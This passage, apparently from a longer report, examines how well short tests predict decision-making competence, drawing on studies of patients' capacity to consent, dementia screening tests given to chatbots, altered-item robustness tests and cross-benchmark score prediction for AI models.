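|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 15% | 69% | 83% |
| 20 to 24 | 2% | 23% | 41% |
| Above 24 | 0.4% | 5% | 10% |

A test can have an excellent area under the curve and still give no information about the capacity of many patients. For example, among 100 patients without capacity, 60 might score low, 30 in the middle and 10 high, while among 100 patients with capacity, 5 might score low, 30 in the middle and 65 high. A middle score is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the test gives no information about the capacity of the 60 patients who receive one. The area under the curve is still about 0.86, because it compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other, and only 900 of those 10,000 pairs consist of two middle scorers. In the other pairs, at least one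 patient has a low or high score, and the test usually ranks the two correctly.

*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a real proxy with the same area under the curve, 0.86. Researchers measured insight into illness in 64 psychiatric inpatients without psychotic disorders and compared it with a structured judgement of each patient's capacity. Every patient who lacked capacity had poor insight, but so did 56% of the patients who had capacity. A hospital that relied on insight would have overruled those patients even though they were entitled to decide.

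This matters more to a hospital choosing an AI system than to a doctor assessing a patient, because the serious candidates usually have similar scores. A study that included some terrible systems could report an area under the curve of 0.93 because the exam separated them from the good ones. The exam might still not help the hospital choose between two systems that both score in the nineties. If all the candidates fall into one band, the hospital needs the likelihood ratio for that band.

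### Obvious cases and doubtful ones

A study's choice of patients can also make a test look better or worse than it is. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009) assessed 195 consecutive patients on a medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or so severely impaired that they plainly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist found that another 14 lacked capacity. Of those 14, a short capacity questionnaire identified five (35.7%), while experienced clinicians identified eight (57.1%).

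If the researchers had counted the 38 obvious cases as successes for the questionnaire, its sensitivity would have risen from 36% to 83% (43 of 52 patients), but it would have performed no better on the cases that were in doubt. Benchmark scores for AI systems can be inflated in the same way if any decent system answers most of the questions correctly. The questionnaire's poor result also shows that a test can ask about the right subject and still not be valid.

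Relying on clinicians' judgement alone may be worse than using a test, however. Sessums and Zembrzuska found that clinicians were usually right when they judged that a patient lacked capacity, with a likelihood ratio of 7.9, but that they recognized only 42% of the patients who lacked it. On a ward of 100 inpatients, 26 would lack capacity and the doctors would notice about 11 of them. A short test could help them find some of the other 15, provided that someone then properly assessed the patients it flagged.

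*The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hewins, Zienius and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 100 people with suspected brain tumours, 25 of whom could not validly consent to surgery. The neurosurgical team had missed almost half of those 25. A quick test that asked patients to name as many animals as they could in a minute identified 96% of those without capacity, but only 63% of those with capacity passed it. Adding a test of recalling a name and address raised these figures to 100% and 83%.

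With both tests, about 38 of the 100 patients would get a warning, and 13 of those would be capable of deciding. The tests are therefore good for choosing whom to interview for longer, but bad for deciding when somebody else should sign the consent form. Hewins and colleagues recommend only the first use, and say that the tests should not be seen as a proxy for assessing capacity. A hospital could similarly use a poor benchmark score to reject an AI system early and a good one to justify a fuller examination.

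### Abilities that a cognitive test can miss

The Mini-Mental mostly tests memory, attention and language. A patient needs these to understand what a doctor has explained, but she can have all of them and still fail to see that the explanation applies to her.

*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* summarizes a 1995 study by Grisso and Appelbaum that measured understanding, appreciation and reasoning in 92 inpatients with major depression. Twenty-two of them (23.9%) were impaired in at least one ability. Eleven were impaired in appreciation, seven in reasoning and five in understanding, so even a perfect test of understanding would have found only five of the 22. Impairment in one ability alone doesn't mean that a patient lacks capacity, and the study did not compare these impairments with scores on a cognitive test. But a test that mainly detects failures of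 understanding will pass many patients in this group who are impaired in other ways.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), the structured interview mentioned earlier, provides more direct evidence. The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, then asks questions and scores the patient's understanding from 0 to 6, appreciation from 0 to 4, reasoning from 0 to 8 and expression of a choice from 0 to 2. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, note that its creators did not want the scores used as diagnostic criteria and that nobody has validated a pass mark.

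Vossberg and colleagues gave an adapted MacCAT-T and a set of cognitive tests to 30 patients with early Alzheimer's disease. The cognitive tests tracked understanding best. Understanding had a correlation of 0.61 with naming animals and 0.42 with delayed recall of a word list. Appreciation and reasoning each correlated with only one cognitive measure.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that cognitive tests miss appreciation. The patients' average score for appreciation was 3.97 out of 4, which, with the small spread that the study reports, implies that 29 patients had full marks and one lost a single point. No test can track an ability that hardly varies, and the only statistically significant correlation with appreciation depends on that one patient. The decision, whether to take a drug for dementia, was also hypothetical, and some patients who could discuss it sensibly might have done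 worse when making a real choice.

The brain tumour studies suggest the opposite. In one group of 26 patients, tests of word recognition and animal naming together accounted for more than half of the variation in appreciation. The researchers chose the best predictors from several tests, which tends to exaggerate the figure in a small group, but the relation was probably not just luck. A tumour can damage several abilities at once, in which case a test of one is a reasonable guide to the others. Depression, by contrast, can convince a patient that no treatment could help her while leaving her memory and language mostly intact.

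So the accuracy of a short test depends on why people fail the functional standard. For AI systems, we would need to know whether poor appreciation usually comes with poor medical knowledge, as it seems to in people with brain tumours, or often occurs without it, as in people with depression. A system that knows the medical textbooks but does not notice that a patient's kidneys are failing would be more like the patients with depression, and it would pass a test of knowledge.

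### How far the experts agree

Studies like these treat an expert's judgement as correct, but experts often disagree. The kappa of 0.14 that Appelbaum cites comes from *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), in which physicians experienced in assessing dementia judged 16 healthy older adults and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Disagreement is most likely in mild dementia because many of these patients are close to whatever threshold a physician uses.

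Assessors agree more about patients' capacity when they follow a clear procedure. When two interviewers used the MacCAT-T to assess 55 psychiatric patients in separate interviews up to a week apart, the kappa for their yes-or-no verdicts was 0.82. In another study, raters read transcripts of interviews with 40 medical inpatients and reached a mean kappa of 0.76. By contrast, *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* found significant variation among five specialists, including two psychiatrists and a geriatrician, who judged patients without a standardized instrument. Few clinicians use such instruments, and Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, put the share of psychiatrists who use tools like the MacCAT-T at 4%.

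The procedure used to judge capacity may also affect how many people fail. In the review of depression, 31% of 67 inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment according to structured judgements, whereas physicians who judged without a structure found only one such patient among 35. These were different patients in different hospitals, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference, but a test that agreed well with one set of judgements is unlikely to have agreed well with the other.

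Errors in the reference standard can make even a perfect test look mediocre. Suppose that 26 of 100 patients lack capacity and a test identifies exactly those 26, but the experts misjudge one in ten patients, both among those who have capacity and among those who lack it. The experts would find incapacity in about 31 patients, of whom only about 23 would really lack it. The test would flag only those 23 of the 31, so its sensitivity would appear to be 76%. This calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the test. If the experts know the score and defer to it, or if the same thing misleads both, the test will look better than it is. Articulate patients, for instance, may impress an expert and also score well on a test of language. Fluency may also mislead experts who review a language model's work, because nearly everything it writes is fluent.

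### Whether the experts apply the right standard

Experts could agree perfectly and still apply a bad standard. Fogal and Schwan argue that the current standard is bad and that medicine should abandon the concept of decision-making capacity.

Fogal and Schwan imagine two 40-year-olds, Hansel and Gretel, who both have a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe that has caused sepsis, and each refuses to have it amputated, partly out of paranoid distrust of the doctors. They are equally able to understand, appreciate and reason about the choice. But Hansel also has diabetes and a lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's would be treatable. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal.

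The usual account of capacity reaches this result by demanding greater abilities when more is at stake, so that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. Fogal and Schwan raise three objections. First, capacity is supposed to track autonomy, but Hansel's refusal is just as autonomous as Gretel's. Second, the account is supposed to rule out paternalism, yet it lets doctors overrule Hansel for his own good and present this as a finding about his mind. Third, a verdict of incapacity can't justify taking the decision away from Hansel, because the doctors considered whether he should have it in reaching that verdict.

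If Fogal and Schwan are right, no cognitive test could agree completely with expert verdicts. Hansel and Gretel would get the same score on any test of ability, but experts would still give them different verdicts. Fogal and Schwan also cite an experiment in which the risks and benefits of a patient's decision clearly influenced experienced clinicians. Some of the disagreement between short tests and experts may therefore reflect the stakes rather than weaknesses in the tests.

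Fogal and Schwan argue that no fixed standard of capacity works if it has to apply whatever the risk. A standard low enough to let impaired patients refuse a painkiller would also let them refuse a life-saving operation, and one high enough to prevent that would stop them from making minor choices.

Kim, in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defends the variable standard. He pictures a scale of measured ability from 0 to 100, with a zone of uncertainty between the obviously incompetent and the obviously competent. A threshold that ignores risk has to be in the middle of the zone. He would lower it for safe decisions and raise it for dangerous ones, trading one kind of error for the other. On this view, the danger gives Hansel's doctors a reason to prefer one kind of mistake while they are unsure how able he is, but doesn't make him less able. This is a good answer for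 most real patients, whose abilities nobody can measure exactly, but not for the case as Fogal and Schwan describe it, where we know that the two patients' abilities are equal and still want to treat them differently.

Abandoning capacity would also be difficult in practice. Appel (2023), in *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards*, found that 41 American states and the District of Columbia define it by statute. Ten of these jurisdictions include three or four of the usual abilities, and another 23 include two, so doctors there can't simply adopt a different standard. Appel (2026), in *Irrational People Have Rights Too*, nevertheless argues for a different standard, because the law does not demand such rational thinking for other high-stakes decisions. He would follow patients' known values, or their consistent preferences if their values are unknown. His proposal is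 meant to protect people who have strong preferences that they can't explain, so it has little bearing on an AI system that decides for others.

Fogal and Schwan's remedy would suit AI systems better. They keep understanding, appreciation and reasoning as rough guides to autonomy, but want a validated, graded measure that doctors weigh openly against the stakes. They object more to the yes-or-no verdict than to measuring the abilities behind it. An evaluator could likewise report how well a system meets each part of the functional standard, and leave the hospital to decide how much authority that justifies, given how much harm each of the two errors would do.

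### Adapting the design for AI systems

The evaluators would first have to name a specific decision, because fitness to give medical advice is too broad for anyone to judge. They could ask whether the system is fit to recommend for or against below-knee amputation for patients with diabetic foot ulcers, using a particular hospital's records. A surgeon could say what a competent decision of that kind must take into account. Karneboge and colleagues took this approach for patients considering a new class of Alzheimer's drugs. They surveyed 21 experts twice about what a patient should understand, and the experts agreed on 85% of the features, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks that they considered.

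The cases should be consecutive, like the patients in the Ontario study, so that nobody can select the ones the system handles well. They should include doubtful cases and incomplete records. Two experts would independently judge each system's full performance, including what it asked for, what it recommended and why, and whether it recognized that a case was beyond its ability. A panel would settle their disagreements. The evaluators should also publish how often the experts disagreed before the panel met, because a test can't be expected to agree with experts much better than they agree with each other.

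The experts should not know the system's name or its score on the short test. A surgeon who knows that a system got 96% on the licensing exam may assume it had a good reason for an odd recommendation. The evaluators should also choose the score bands before they see the experts' verdicts, so that they can't pick the boundaries that make the test look best.

Results by band would show a hospital whether the test distinguishes among the systems it might buy. Each band needs a likelihood ratio with a confidence interval, because the estimated ratio can be very imprecise. Another short instrument in Sessums and Zembrzuska's review, the Hopkins Competency Assessment Test, had the best ratio of all, 54, but its interval ran from 3.5 to 846. If the prior chance of incapacity is 26%, a ratio at the lower end would raise it to 55% and one at the upper end to more than 99%.

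Evaluators of AI systems would have to compare test scores with experts' verdicts more often than evaluators of patients do. Doctors can still use ratios from 1999 because the relation between memory and judgement in older people has probably not changed much, and because nobody trains patients to do well on the Mini-Mental. A developer can replace a model in an afternoon, and any change to the model, its instructions or the records it can search might alter the relation between the score and the verdicts. Even a small change needs a check, though repeating only the doubtful cases may be enough.

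### Repeated runs and independent subjects

To find out whether a short test identifies fit systems, evaluators need to test many systems, some fit and some unfit. The Ontario study had 100 patients. Running one language model 100 times is more like interviewing the same patient 100 times, which would reveal a lot about her but almost nothing about whether the Mini-Mental works for other people. Systems built from the same base model are related, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated systems.

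Trials of a single system answer the narrower question of how often that system fails. If it handles *n* independent cases without a failure, a convenient formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit for its failure rate. Let *p* be the true rate. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and we look for the largest *p* at which this is still at least 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is roughly

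*p* = 3/*n*.

With no failures in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 cases, and evaluators would need 3,000 cases without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. The same calculation applies to the two quick tests for people with brain tumours. They missed none of the 25 patients who lacked capacity, but their true miss rate could be as high as about 12%.

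The cases must be independent, and they must resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Suppose the 300 trials are really 30 patients' records, each run ten times. If the system always does the same thing with the same record, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 10%, not 1%. If the repeated runs vary somewhat, the number of independent trials is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

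where *m* is the number of runs per record and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same record. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, 300 trials are worth about 37, and the limit is about 8%. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether a system gives the same patient different advice on different days.

The rule of three also shows how hard it would be to validate a short test as a reason for trusting a system. In the earlier example, where trusting an unfit system was 20 times as bad as refusing a fit one, the test could justify trust only if no more than 4.75% of unfit systems passed it. To establish that with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to test about 63 independent unfit systems and see every one fail. Most hospitals would find it easier to test the one system they want to use on 300 real cases, and to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

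## Human tests given to AI systems, and what happens when the questions change

Doctors who suspect early dementia often use the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test much like the Mini-Mental State Examination. The patient names animals, repeats sentences, subtracts sevens, copies a cube, draws a clock and recalls five words. A score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, gave the test to five chatbots and reported signs of mild cognitive impairment in all but one. Developers have since replaced all five, so the scores don't describe current chatbots, but the study still illustrates what can go wrong when researchers give a machine a test made for people.

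### A dementia test for chatbots

The chatbots received the same instructions as patients, typed instead of spoken, and a neurologist marked the answers by the official guidelines. Some tasks needed adjusting. Patients tap whenever the examiner reads out the letter A, but the chatbots received the letters in writing and printed an asterisk or the word "tap". Some chatbots had to make the drawings out of keyboard characters.

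| Task (maximum points) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining numbers and letters in order (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a cube (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing a clock (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowing the time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything else (14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
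| Total (30) | 25 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 22 |

GPT-4 and Claude each scored one point below the normal range, after losing two points for not saying where they were. Claude answered that the place would depend on where the user was. Dayan and colleagues compare this to the way patients with dementia turn a question back on the doctor. But the answer seems reasonable for a program that hasn't been told where the conversation is taking place. With those two points, both models would have scored 27, which is in the normal range.

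The drawing failures were more genuine. When asked for a clock showing ten past eleven, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 both put the hands in the wrong position, though GPT-4o's clock was photorealistic and Gemini wrote "10 past 11" on its picture. Claude could describe the correct route through the numbers and letters but couldn't draw it. *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI* (2024) explains that a distorted clock outline drawn by a patient suggests damage to particular parts of the brain. A language model has no parietal lobe, so a similar drawing doesn't have the same explanation.

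The result also depends heavily on which tasks the examiner keeps. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted the Wechsler intelligence scale for AI systems and left out three subtests that require hand movements, which made a processing speed score impossible to calculate. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude would all have scored 23 out of 23 if Dayan and colleagues had similarly dropped the three drawing tasks and the questions about place.

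### The objections and the reply

Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* quotes two letters of objection to the BMJ, which published the study. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital, wrote that the test was designed for human cognition and that failures at spatial tasks are irrelevant to the text-based work a chatbot might do in a clinic. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou noted that nobody had tested the same model more than once over time. The study therefore couldn't show decline. A reader pointed out under Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) that Gemini 1.0 scored lower than Gemini 1.5 because it was a weaker model from the start.

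Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. The paper appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which is known for humorous research, and it suggests at one point that the gap between the two Gemini models may indicate rapidly progressing dementia. He said the serious purpose was to show how human thinking differs from the way language models process information, so his team questioned the models as they would people.

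This is a fair defence of the jokes, but the paper is serious when it concludes that its findings challenge the assumption that AI will soon replace doctors. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, repeats that conclusion under a headline that many readers would take at face value. Awwad's objection is strong against the drawing tasks but weaker against the picture interpretation tests, since a system that advises on foot ulcers might well have to look at photographs of them.

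Healthy people also fail some of these tasks. In *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test*, an analysis of a South African workplace sample, 69% of about 400 people copied the cube correctly and 81% set the clock's hands correctly. Only 30% correctly repeated the harder of the two sentences, a task all five chatbots passed.

### How newer models do

*Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* gave the Montreal test, the Mini-Mental and a clock-drawing test to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six other models, three times each. Claude did best but didn't get full marks on either the Montreal test or the Mini-Mental. The models were generally good at language, and the hardest tasks were again drawing the clock and joining the numbers and letters. *The AI Imitation Game* (2025) gave six models a different screening test for older people, and many had trouble with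 recall and spatial tasks.

Models have become better at reading clocks, which is a different skill from drawing them. The Decoder reported that the best model on the ClockBench benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, compared with 89.1% for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported scores of 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for people.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three psychological tests for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors such as reopening an empty box. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their previous moves. The models could always see their previous moves,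 but GPT-5 scored only 0.631 when it was shown the boxes as pictures, and 0.989 when it was also given a text description.

So people mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they already had, at least when it came as a picture. The models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look very poor or fairly good.

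In another test, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. On the picture version, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one already shown to be wrong. This test is closer to a decision-maker's work than drawing a clock is, because a doctor also has to stick with a sound diagnosis and abandon a refuted one.

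### What a fail or a pass would show

A badly drawn clock is hardly evidence of anything in a system that reads typed notes and recommends for or against amputation. Low scores are a warning sign in patients because the same disease often damages both spatial ability and judgement. Nobody has shown that the two fail together in language models, and Claude's correct description of a route it couldn't draw suggests that one can fail without the other. Failing the test would matter more for a system whose work depends on images.

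A pass would show even less. The test screens for the loss of abilities a person used to have. If a retired accountant scores 28, her doctor can assume that she probably still has the judgement she used to run her affairs for forty years. A chatbot with the same score has no such past. Even for the accountant, a score of 28 would not be a reason to let her choose patients for surgery.

An interview about a particular decision would come closer to the functional standard. However, searches of PubMed, a preprint archive and the web found no study that scored an AI system with the MacCAT-T, a structured interview about consent to treatment, or a similar instrument. The nearest work uses AI to help assess people. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' performance on standardized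 case descriptions with the recommendations of an interdisciplinary medical board.

A chatbot given the MacCAT-T could easily earn many of the points. It could earn the points for understanding by rephrasing the interviewer's explanation of the illness and the treatment. The appreciation questions ask patients whether they believe they have the illness, so an examiner would have to rewrite them to be about someone else. The examiner would probably learn more by changing a detail of the case to see whether the chatbot still answered correctly.

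### How an altered-item test works

An altered-item test checks whether a model's score drops when an examiner changes a question in a way that should not affect a competent answerer. Suppose a model correctly answers this question: "A man with type 2 diabetes has severe kidney failure. Which of these drugs should his doctor stop because of his kidneys?" The examiner then replaces the correct option.

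| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | Metformin | None of the other answers |
| B | Atorvastatin | Atorvastatin |
| C | Amlodipine | Amlodipine |
| D | Levothyroxine | Levothyroxine |
| Correct answer | A | A |

Someone who knows that metformin is dangerous when the kidneys fail will notice that it is missing, check that the other three drugs are acceptable and choose A. A model that has only learned to associate "metformin" with exam questions about diabetes and kidneys no longer has a familiar answer to pick.

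The examiner makes the same kind of change to many questions, and a clinician checks that each new answer is correct. The model then answers both versions under the same settings, and the examiner compares them pair by pair. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right before the change and 70 after it, it may have lost ten correct answers, or it may have lost 25 and gained 15. The scores are the same in both cases, but the second has four times as many changed answers. The examiner should also repeat the original questions unchanged, because many models vary their answers at random. If six answers in 100 change on the repeat, a similar number of changes in the altered set is little evidence that the alteration had an effect.

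A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* replaced the correct option in medical questions with "none of the other answers", and the models' accuracy fell. Much of the current interest in such tests began with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned school arithmetic problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers without changing how the problems are solved.

Researchers can also keep the concept the same and change the task. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can usually also complete a verse in it, so teachers reasonably accept the explanation as evidence of the skill. If a model can explain a concept without being able to apply it, an examiner has to test both abilities.

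SimpleToM tests separately whether a model can state what another person believes and whether it can use that belief to predict what the person will do. For example, if a factory has put the wrong drug in a sealed vial with an ordinary label, a model may say correctly that the nurse doesn't know, but then predict that she will report the vial instead of giving the injection. SimpleToM found that models were much better at stating beliefs than at predicting behaviour from them. One of Scott Starson's psychiatrists made a similar distinction between repeating a drug's side effects and appreciating them.

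The models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the best models of 2026 still have these weaknesses. Newer models may reason better, and developers may have trained them on altered questions.

### Changing how a patient is described

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) expanded 200 patient cases to 800 texts by altering the descriptions. The cases came from cancer summaries, health questions on Reddit, medical exams and dermatology. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound unsure or excitable. For the exam and dermatology cases, they also had two chatbots act out a conversation between doctor and patient, which a model then summarized.

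Four models answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Three medical students, from a group of 36, answered the same questions. The models recommended managing at home less often than the students did, with an average difference of about 37%. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, while conversations and summaries affected the students more.

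The conclusion about gender and style is less secure than it looks. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text tells you about the answer to the altered one:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where *a* is the original answer, *b* is the altered answer and the sum covers all combinations of yes and no. Suppose a model says "no" to all 100 original cases and to all 100 altered ones. It has changed nothing, but its mutual information is 0, because its answers never varied. A student who says "yes" to half of the cases and changes ten answers, five in each direction, gets about 0.37 with natural logarithms. On this measure she is more consistent than the model that never changed its mind.

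The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended some medical resource, so their low mutual information may come partly from giving nearly everyone the same answer. For the conversations and summaries, the researchers counted how often answers changed, and anyone who always gives the same answer does well on that measure. Some of the contrast between the two findings may therefore come from the different measures.

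No student saw two versions of the same case, either, so an answer might have changed only because a different student gave it. But this can't easily explain the shift in the students' average answers. When they read summaries instead of the original descriptions, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and medical resources 20% less often. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hidden or played down important information. If so, an AI system could affect a decision about a patient even when a person makes it.

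The study didn't score accuracy, so it can't show who was right. It tested GPT-4, two Llama models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and newer models may or may not be steadier.

### When the change makes the question harder

A lower score on altered questions is evidence of a shortcut only if the alteration didn't also make them harder or change their meaning. In an example from MedPerturb's instructions for writing summaries, a 22-year-old with chest pain says, "There's no mention of a family history of heart disease or autoimmune problems", and the summary changes this to "There's no family history of heart disease or autoimmune problems". The instructions forbid changing the content, but this summary turns missing information into reassuring information. A careful doctor would ask about family history after reading the first version but might not after reading the second.

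Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" can also create ambiguity. Medical exams often ask for the best of several reasonable treatments. If the examiner removes the best one, a knowledgeable doctor could still defend choosing the second-best. In the example about kidney failure, none of the three remaining drugs is a defensible choice, but a clinician would have to check every question for this problem.

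People also do worse when a task takes an unfamiliar form. Haznitrama and colleagues used Raven's matrices, in which people work out what completes a pattern. People get about 81% right with the usual pictures, but nine volunteers got only 43% right when the patterns were made of symbols and they chose from a list. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different puzzles, but the lower score is no reason to think that people don't understand the picture version.

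Changing the format can also raise a model's score. On the same symbol puzzles, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5% when it had to write out the answer instead of choosing one, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%. The two models scored about the same when choosing answers, but GPT-5 led by 22 points when writing them out.

Researchers can partly address this by giving both versions of the test to competent people. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 75%. If doctors' scores fall from 80% to 62%, the changes seem to have made the questions harder for everyone, since the model lost only two points more than the doctors. If doctors' scores fall only from 80% to 78%, extra difficulty doesn't explain the model's 20-point loss well, and its original score probably depended on something other than medical knowledge.

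### Questions designed to defeat memorized patterns

Some researchers call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models combine familiar patterns of words without understanding what the words mean. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this claim. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking. The models saw no examples and had to write text that looked very different from ordinary language to follow the rules.

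In one experiment, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. One version asked for an ordinary English story. Another said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt should have used the rare pairs about equally often in both. After the researchers removed extraneous text, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's median English story and 57% in its median new-language story. The figures were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and 63% for Qwen with thinking. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two.

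In a harder task, models had to translate sentences into a system that shared no characters with the prompt, and some produced exact matches to the answer key. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from their materials and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that these models can form some abstractions, not that they understand as people do. These are first results, and because of a copying error, two-thirds of the prompts for one version of the story task had identical wording. Still, it is hard to see how a model could produce a correct translation in unfamiliar characters without using the meaning of the instructions. Newer models have no gap to close here, since GPT-4o was already an old model.

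Following an unusual rule on request is only part of what a decision-maker has to do. The prompt specified which rule the models should use, but a doctor reading a patient's notes has to realize that the kidney results rule out the usual drug, although nobody has written that in the notes.

### Why surviving the changes is not enough

If a model's score collapses after a fair change that competent people handle easily, the original pass is no longer good evidence of competence. The model may still be competent at some version of the task, but the test hasn't shown it. If the score holds steady, that rules out only the shortcuts this change would have exposed. For example, a model could handle reworded questions perfectly and still fail when a patient's notes leave out an allergy.

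If a test changes only details that should not affect the answer, such as the patient's gender or tone of voice, a system that sends every patient to the clinic will pass it. To catch such a system, the examiner also needs to change details that should alter the recommendation. For example, a system that recommends metformin for a patient with normal kidney function should not recommend it when that function falls to nearly nothing.

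A hospital could build such pairs from its own records and use them to rule out bad systems cheaply. It couldn't treat the systems that pass as fit to decide, because each pair tests a change that somebody thought of in advance. It would also have to keep the pairs private, since developers can train their models on any altered questions that become public.

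## How well scores predict other performance across AI models

The strongest statistical argument for short tests comes from comparing many models. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few scores can predict most of the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the others. When they used a model's scores on only five benchmarks, the median error in predicting its other scores was 3.93 points.

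The method describes each model with two numbers and each benchmark with two weights. It multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a predicted percentage. Using more than two numbers per model made the predictions worse.

The method also worked for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using five of each model's own scores and a table of scores that predated its release. The median error was 4.83 points. Some of that error probably comes from the published scores themselves, since changing the testing software can move a score by more than five points. But they chose the best five benchmarks using the same table whose scores they were predicting, so the figure of 3.93 probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

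People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain this, an unobserved ability that affects every score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 591 language models and named it "Artificial General Ability". If such a factor also determined how well a system makes real decisions, almost any good test would be a fair guide to whether the system is fit to make them.

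### How 100 questions can replace 14,000

Questions within a benchmark overlap too, and researchers can use this to shorten it. Many of them rely on item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people such as the SAT. Its basic formula gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take a question with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2. A model with an ability of 0 has an even chance of answering it, a model at 1 has an 88% chance and a model at −1 has a 12% chance. Since even a hopeless model can guess, a version for multiple-choice questions adds a guessing rate *c*:

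P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

With five options, *c* is 0.2, and the weakest of the three models now has about a 30% chance.

Researchers estimate these values by finding the ones that best explain a table of right and wrong answers from many models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this in *tinyBenchmarks* with 395 models and four benchmarks, including MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They sorted the questions into 100 groups that seemed to require similar abilities and kept the most typical question from each. Each kept question is weighted by the size of its group, so one that represents 280 of the 14,000 questions counts for 2% of the score. They also used a new model's 100 answers to estimate its ability, used that in the formula to predict its other 13,900 answers, and combined the resulting score with the weighted one.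 The average error was about two points, and in one check on 99 models the error exceeded four points only once.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, selected questions by how much they reveal. They began with 28,632 questions from six benchmarks and the answers of more than 5,000 models. In the basic version of the theory, the information a question gives about a model's ability is

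*a*² × P × (1 − P).

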